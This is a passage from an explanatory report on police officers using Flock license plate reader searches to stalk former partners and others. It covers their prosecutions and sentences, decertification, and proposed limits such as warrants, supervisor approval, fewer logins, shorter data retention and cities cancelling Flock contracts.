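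| Marquis Dillard, Savannah, Georgia | More than 400 | 2 plate data misdemeanors, 1 oath charge | About 200 per plate data count |

Heneghan, a sheriff's deputy, allegedly searched for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew. He faces more than four times as many counts as Klein, over far fewer alleged searches. Prosecutors allege that Klein misused Flock "for a nongovernmental purpose" and intended to gain a benefit or to harm or defraud someone. They therefore have to prove more about his motive than a Georgia prosecutor would. Neither man had a reported conviction by late November 2026.

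Georgia's statute sets its penalty "for each such offense," which suggests that prosecutors there could charge each search as a separate offense. In Savannah, they brought only two plate data counts against Dillard.

Separate counts help prosecutors because a jury can reject some and still convict on the rest. A long list of counts also pressures a defendant to accept a plea deal. Judges often let prison terms for related crimes run at the same time, so more counts don't necessarily mean a proportionally longer sentence.

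### From severance pay to six years in prison

At least eight of the 92 people on the stalking tally have pleaded guilty or no contest or been convicted at trial. News outlets and officials have reported sentences for seven of them, of whom four received probation and three went to jail or prison. The table compares those seven with officers who received lighter treatment or still await an outcome.

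| Officer | Employment | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas | Suspended for two days | No charge reported |
| Lieutenant in Porter County, Indiana | Demoted, suspended and barred from Flock | No charge reported |
| Officer in St. Petersburg, Florida | Resigned | Prosecutors declined to file charges |
| Frank McGrath, Kenosha County, Wisconsin | Resigned with severance pay | Charged with two felonies, August 2026 |
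| Josue Ayala, Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Resigned | One year's probation and a $500 fine |
| Victor Heiar, Kechi, Kansas | Fired | 18 months' probation |
| Coty Hall, Niceville, Florida | Fired | Probation |
| Jarmarus Brown, Orange City, Florida | Apparently dismissed | Five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| Cristian Morales, Menasha, Wisconsin | Resigned | Six months in jail and three years' probation |
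| Michael McSherry, Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania | Not reported | About 11 months in jail |
| Alexander Vanny, Riverside County, California | No longer a deputy | Six years in prison |

Neither the number of searches nor violence does much to explain the sentences. Morales ran far fewer searches than Ayala but received a heavier sentence because he was convicted of a felony. Hall received probation despite pleading no contest to battery as well as stalking and computer misuse.

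Vanny's sentence is by far the longest, but the plate search was a small part of his case. A jury convicted him of ten charges in December 2025, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026. Prosecutors said he stalked and "humiliated" his former fiancée for months, following her around town and hiding a camera in her roommate's bathroom. According to the Institute for Justice, after he was arrested for kidnapping her, he used Flock to track one of her friends.

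His attorney told the Post that the case focused on Vanny photographing the plate of a man who had driven away from a bar with her, and that Vanny had acted out of concern for her. Whichever account is right, his six-year sentence is weak evidence of the usual penalty for misusing a plate reader.

The fellow deputy McGrath allegedly tracked told the Post that the lack of criminal charges had made it harder for her to move on. Prosecutors charged him in August 2026, about 11 months after the searches.

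### Whether an officer can be hired elsewhere

Firing removes an officer from one department, but the state's licensing board usually has to revoke the officer's certification (decertification) to end their police career across the state. The board can act without a criminal conviction, as Kansas did with Lee Nygaard, the former Sedgwick police chief. Utah suspended the certification of Jose Baires, a Tooele County deputy who had used Flock to search for the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing. Baires told a reporter that he no longer worked in law enforcement.

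Decertification can take months. Kansas revoked Heiar's certification almost five months after his guilty plea and Nygaard's about ten months after his last known searches. Until a board acts, an officer who has resigned may be eligible for another police job. An officer can also avoid a disciplinary finding by leaving before the investigation ends, as several people on the stalking tally did.

Revocation of an officer's certification applies only in the state that orders it. Other states can check a national index of decertified officers, but no federal law requires a local department to consult it before hiring. The index also doesn't list officers whose states never took action against their certification.

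Menasha hired Morales despite a clear warning, and a judge later barred him from police work.

Some officers work for more than one department. William Copp was an officer in Prairie Grove, Illinois, and the police chief of nearby Holiday Hills when authorities arrested him for allegedly using Flock to search for former partners. Prairie Grove fired him, but Holiday Hills was still reviewing whether to keep him as chief as of the Institute for Justice's November tally.

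## Limits that apply before a search is made

Audits and prosecutions come after an officer has seen where someone drove. An earlier limit must either involve a second person before the officer sees the results or reduce the data the officer can search. Both kinds of limit delay or prevent some legitimate searches, and police and campaigners disagree about how much that matters.

### A judge's warrant

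To get a warrant, an officer gives a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause, meaning a good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The judge can refuse. If Flock searches required a warrant, Josue Ayala, who looked up his girlfriend's car in Milwaukee by typing "investigation," would have had to invent a crime and swear to it, risking a perjury charge.

The Institute for Justice has campaigned nationally for a warrant requirement since August 2025, through lawsuits and a model state bill. In the institute's *New Nationwide Campaign Seeks to Stop Warrantless Use of License Plate Reader* (2025), attorney Joshua Windham argues that police can now search "for nefarious reasons or no reason at all." His colleague Michael Soyfer, quoted by IBTimes UK, says the systems put private information about people's movements "in the hands of every officer," which makes stalking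 predictable. If he is right, better hiring would not solve the problem, because open access creates it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU base their arguments on what stored sightings reveal when police combine them. In announcing the two groups' lawsuit against San Jose, California, EFF described the city's database as a record of drivers' "private habits, movements, and associations." EFF wants police to get a warrant, at a minimum, before they search past records for a specific vehicle, because such a search lets them retrace a person's past movements. The ACLU has argued for warrants alongside EFF in court. ACLU policy analyst Jay Stanley has also supported a weaker rule that would require a case number for every search.

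A warrant rule would address most of the documented cases. Jarmarus Brown, Victor Heiar and Lee Nygaard were not investigating the women they searched for, so they had no crime to put before a judge. George Oppedyk, the Idaho sheriff, had none either, and unlike his chief deputy, a judge would not have worked for him.

EFF's wording covers past records but not hot lists. A rule limited to past records would not have stopped the Monroe County deputy in Florida, who used a hot list alert to find the actress he pursued.

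A legal requirement also doesn't block a search. When police break a warrant rule, the usual remedy is for a judge to throw out the evidence, as happened in the Tulsa case. Losing evidence is serious for a detective, but an officer following a former partner never meant to use the results in court. To stop him, the software would have to block the search until someone had entered or confirmed a warrant. A warrant rule might still give his victim a stronger basis for a federal civil rights lawsuit.

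#### What police and Flock say against it

Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, says that officers who need plate information mostly need it quickly. He told the Post that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat, and that rules that significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Quinn now advises police agencies and technology vendors, so he has a stake in how plate readers are regulated, but investigators do often search within minutes of a crime.

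A warrant requirement would probably not delay the most urgent searches. Fourth Amendment law lets police act without a warrant in an emergency, and the Supreme Court said in *Carpenter* that this exception covers phone location records, for example when someone is in imminent danger. A plate search for a kidnapped child would fall under the same exception.

A warrant rule would cause more problems in ordinary cases. A detective with a partial plate from a burglary may be searching because there isn't yet probable cause against anyone, and the rule could prevent that search.

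An emergency exception also needs its own safeguard. Cristian Morales, who passed off his searches in Menasha, Wisconsin, as "welfare" checks, could have claimed an emergency as easily. An agency could flag warrantless emergency searches for review, as Flock plans to do for searches without a case code. The reviewer would then check a short list instead of the whole log.

A warrant rule would also be difficult to apply because police run more searches than judges could review. Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years come to about 315 a day. Police searched San Jose's database about 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025, according to IJ's case documents as reported by IBTimes UK. Requiring warrants would therefore end most of these searches rather than delay them. Nobody can say how much police would lose, because so many logged reasons are as vague as "inv."

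A Flock spokesman told the Post that the company isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant." He has a point about responsibility, since legislatures and courts normally decide when police need one. The claim about capability is harder to accept, because the screen that will require a case code could also require a warrant number. Flock might not be able to confirm that the warrant was real, but it has not shown that it can confirm case codes either.

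### The Norfolk and San Jose lawsuits

If Flock won't require warrants and legislatures don't, courts still could. Three lawsuits, one in Norfolk and two in San Jose, ask them to.

| Lawsuit | Filed | Claim based on | Ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, federal court | 2024 | Fourth Amendment | City won, January 27, 2026 | On appeal |
| *SIREN v. San Jose*, state court | November 2025 | California Constitution | Dismissed, October 2, 2026 | On appeal |
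| San Jose class action, federal court | April 15, 2026 | Fourth Amendment | None reported | Apparently pending |

The plaintiffs in all three lawsuits object to police being able to search anyone's movements without a warrant, so a win would restrict both honest and dishonest searches. None of the lawsuits is about an officer who stalked someone.

#### Norfolk

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, represented by the Institute for Justice, claim that Norfolk's cameras track them so thoroughly that using the data is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, finding that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy.

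Based on the evidence, the court ruled for the city without a trial because it judged that the cameras don't capture the whole of a person's movements. It called the point at which they might do so elusive, but its answer for Norfolk was "not today," WHRO (2026) reported.

IJ appealed to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), filed on April 13, 2026, contains the plaintiffs' main argument. EFF, the ACLU and New York University's Policing Project support the appeal. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) says that the technology's "sprawling surveillance capabilities" make its use a search. No decision had been reported by early December.

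#### San Jose

San Jose's system has 474 cameras, more than Norfolk's. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued on behalf of two nonprofits that serve the city's residents: SIREN, which works with immigrants, and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). They relied on the state constitution, which guarantees privacy and bans unreasonable searches.

Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the San José license plate reader case before trial. KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José’s Flock Cameras Don’t Invade Privacy* reports that he relied on a 2024 state appeals decision about surveillance cameras in San Diego. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that the appeals court found drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets.

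Nishar and Crocker object in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (2026) that El-Hajj ignored what the Supreme Court has said about collecting someone's locations over time. Although anyone can see a car pass one corner, hardly anyone could note every corner it passed for months. The civil liberties groups had appealed by November 25, 2026, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

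The Institute for Justice's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) announces the other San Jose case. The suit raises a Fourth Amendment claim, as the Norfolk case does, and was still pending in federal court in October.

#### How much history makes a search

The Norfolk ruling came before *Chatrie v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that police had carried out a search when they obtained location records that Google had collected from phones. Stanford law professor Orin Kerr expects the decision to make courts rethink plate readers.

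So far, most judges have distinguished the two technologies. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr describes the earliest ruling he knew of after *Chatrie*. Police investigating two kidnappings had obtained eight photographs showing where the suspect had been, four from each of two California cities. A federal court held that so few images could not reveal all his movements or his private associations.

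Judge Sara Hill found a violation in the Tulsa case, where one search returned a month of data. But the amount of data doesn't explain every ruling. Sanders reported that in Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis reasoned that a camera gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, and that he could not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that nearly all challenges to plate readers have failed. That fits these cases better than Tokson's view that courts are turning against the cameras, since only Hill ruled against the police. Appeals courts could change this quickly. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, heard arguments on the question in July 2026 and had not ruled by mid-September. Crocker's *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*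 (2026) reports that on November 9, in another criminal case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, EFF and the ACLU asked the Sixth Circuit to require warrants.

If appeals courts settle on the amount of data as the test, it would cover many stalking searches. Nygaard's repeated searches could reveal far more about his ex-girlfriend's life than eight photographs could reveal about the life of a kidnapping suspect.

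### A supervisor's approval

A department could choose, without a court requiring it, to withhold search results until a sergeant has read and approved the officer's request. San Jose does not require this approval, and few of the officers in the documented cases appear to have needed it.

A supervisor's approval is faster to get than a warrant and needs no probable cause, so a detective could still follow up a partial plate. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. Spending two minutes on each of Norfolk's roughly 315 daily searches would take ten and a half hours a day, and someone would also have to be available at night. A supervisor with that workload would soon start approving requests without reading them.

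Austin's process for custom hot lists shows that requiring approval in advance can work on a smaller scale. The city had 27 requests in nine months, or three a month, few enough for someone to read properly. A department could get closer to that number by requiring approval only for repeat searches, such as an officer's third search for the same plate in a week. Most routine searches would go through as before, but Ayala, who made about two searches a day, would have needed permission by his second day.

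Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice doubts that requiring a supervisor's approval before a search would help much. The institute quotes him as grouping it with audits, as a modest reform that would at most catch some officers afterwards. This is a little unfair, because a supervisor who refuses a request prevents the search. In Indiana, a sergeant who knew Skylar Thompson's duties could have refused his alleged "traffic analysis" searches on the first day.

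Frommer's argument is stronger for officers who give more plausible false reasons. A supervisor might well have approved a "narcotics" search by Asad Zahir in Kentucky or a "welfare" check by Morales. Requiring approval also doesn't restrain the head of an agency. Nygaard and Michael Steffman were police chiefs, and Oppedyk was a sheriff, so each would have been approving his own searches or asking a subordinate to do it.

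### Fewer users

Departments can also involve a second person by giving fewer people a login, so that an officer without one has to ask someone who has it to run the search. Reason's *San Jose's Creepy and Deeply Intrusive ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 San Jose police employees can search the city's data, as can people at nearly 300 other California agencies.

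A department could limit logins to detectives and a few analysts in its crime center. A patrol officer who needed a plate searched would call one of them and explain why. This adds a few minutes to each search, and more if nobody answers. Patrol officers could still receive hot list alerts about stolen cars, because receiving them doesn't require search access.

Many of the accused, including Ayala, Brown and Zahir, were patrol officers, who would have had to ask a colleague to run each search. Some colleagues would have agreed, as one did in Hall County, Georgia. But anyone running 2,048 searches as a favor would almost certainly have asked what they were for.

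Officers who kept their logins could still misuse them. Tehrangi Chapman was an internal affairs detective in Milwaukee, and the employee charged in Conyers, Georgia, supervised the crime center. Both would keep access under almost any plan to cut logins. But a smaller group is easier to audit. If a department cut its users from 1,000 to 100, a reviewer could compare each person's most-searched plates with case files several times a year.

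Agencies can also limit when and where a login works. A login that worked only during an officer's shifts would have stopped Morales's off-duty searches, but it would also lock out a detective called at home about a missing child.

Limits on outside agencies' access reduce the area an officer can search. In March 2026, San Jose's city council added documentation and authentication requirements for agencies that request its data, according to CAIR. It also banned cameras near abortion clinics, places of worship and some other sensitive sites. Flock is introducing a filter that lets a city open its cameras to other agencies only for chosen offenses, such as stolen vehicles. An officer willing to enter a false reason can presumably choose a permitted offense, so the filter is weak protection against stalking. Refusing to share at all is stronger protection and would help most when the victim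 has moved to another city, but it would not help a victim who lives and works in the officer's own town.

### Shorter retention

Officers cannot search plate records that their agency has deleted. Since August 2026, Flock has recommended keeping records for seven days and has made that the default, down from 30. Langley wrote that existing customers would keep their "current, democratically approved" periods and that every community could still choose its own. The change therefore affects new customers and existing ones that adopt it.

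The table shows how the period affects an officer's search for one car. The figures are based on cameras recording the car 2.5 times a day, a rate in the middle of Norfolk's typical range.

| Retention period | Sightings that one search returns | Searches needed to see a full 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year (San Jose until March 2026) | About 910 | 1 |
| 30 days (Flock's old default, San Jose's new limit) | 75 | 1 |
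| 21 days (Norfolk) | About 53 | 2 |
| 7 days (Flock's new default) | About 18 | 5 |
| 48 hours (the ACLU's recommendation) | 5 | 15 |

Shorter retention protects people best against an officer who searches rarely or becomes suspicious late. After a breakup, he could look back over one week of his former partner's movements instead of a month or a year. But under the seven-day default, an officer who searches every week can see every record before it is deleted, and he can save the results in screenshots. Nygaard and Ayala searched so often that they would have missed almost nothing even with a 48-hour period. Brown searched about every three days, so the ACLU's limit would have left gaps in the results, but Flock's would not.

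Retention limits delete older records, but they do not stop an officer from looking up where a car was an hour ago. Morales wanted to know about a recent clinic visit, and Heiar about a breakfast that same morning.

Shorter periods also force an officer who wants a continuous record to search more often, which makes the pattern easier to spot in the audit log.

#### What investigators lose

When plate data expires, police lose the most in cases where they learn of a crime or identify a suspect's car late. To address this, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep particular plate data for an active investigation after the rest has expired.

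Langley supports the seven-day figure with an analysis showing that more than 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. The ACLU quotes another Flock statement, which puts the figure at roughly 90% of all searches. Langley's version is much narrower because it leaves out searches for a full plate number, which both a stalker who knows the car and a detective with a named suspect would run. So it is weak evidence that police could do without older records in those cases.

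The ACLU calls the shorter default a possible step in the right direction but worries about how Evidence Mode will work. The group sees little harm in preserving only the sightings that police judge to be evidence in a specific case, but if the mode preserves everything that a search touches, Flock could end up keeping data on innocent drivers indefinitely. An officer who attached a false case number to a search might also be able to save a former partner's movements past the deadline.

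Some towns may accept the new default to save money. EFF notes that Flock has sometimes charged customers for longer retention, and Langley offers Evidence Mode free to customers who adopt seven-day retention.

### Switching off or removing the cameras

Some cities have stopped using Flock, including Columbus, Ohio, where Mayor Andrew Ginther halted police use of it. Reports of misuse in the Columbus police also prompted Dallas Baldwin, the sheriff of surrounding Franklin County, to review his office's searches, and the review flagged a deputy. Baldwin did not say what the deputy had searched for, so this may not be a stalking case. His office was still developing an internal auditing process at the time, according to WYSU's *Franklin County Sheriff's Office investigating potential misuse of Flock cameras by deputy*.

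The Franklin County case also shows the limits of removing cameras one agency at a time. The sheriff's office had no contract for stationary Flock cameras and used mobile ones only occasionally, but its investigators could still search Flock data through agreements with several townships. If a city takes down its own cameras but keeps access to its neighbors', its officers can therefore still search much of the data they could search before. If it stops its officers from searching but leaves its cameras running and shared, officers elsewhere can still search the data from those cameras.

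If an agency had withdrawn from Flock completely, with no cameras and no logins, its officers could not have made any of the Flock searches described so far. Withdrawal would also end legitimate searches. Langley says that in July 2026, Flock helped detect over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. Those are company figures, and they don't show how many police would have found without Flock. Tokson mentions outside studies suggesting that plate readers can reduce car thefts.

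Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison from a city that stopped using Flock or cut its officers' access. Such a city could measure how many fewer searches its officers ran and whether they solved fewer cases. Without those numbers, neither Quinn's warning about delay nor the campaigners' belief that police can manage with far fewer searches has been properly tested.

#### How many places have given them up

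In June 2026, TechSpot reported that 53 municipalities in 20 states had "either rejected or deactivated Flock cameras." It cited an unnamed recent report, so the figure is hard to check. "Rejected" also seems to include places that never had a working camera, such as Scarsdale, New York, which canceled its contract to install them after local activists objected.

By November 10, more than 80 cities had canceled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them, according to Tokson. His count covers every manufacturer and is limited to places that had a contract, so the difference between it and the earlier count of 53 doesn't measure growth over those five months. IJ launched its own database of cancellations on August 26.

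Even 80 cities would be a little over 1% of the more than 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates. Neither count separates the places that acted because of stalking from those more worried about immigration enforcement or surveillance in general. Where a city has replaced Flock with a competitor's cameras, an officer may still be able to look up a former partner's car.
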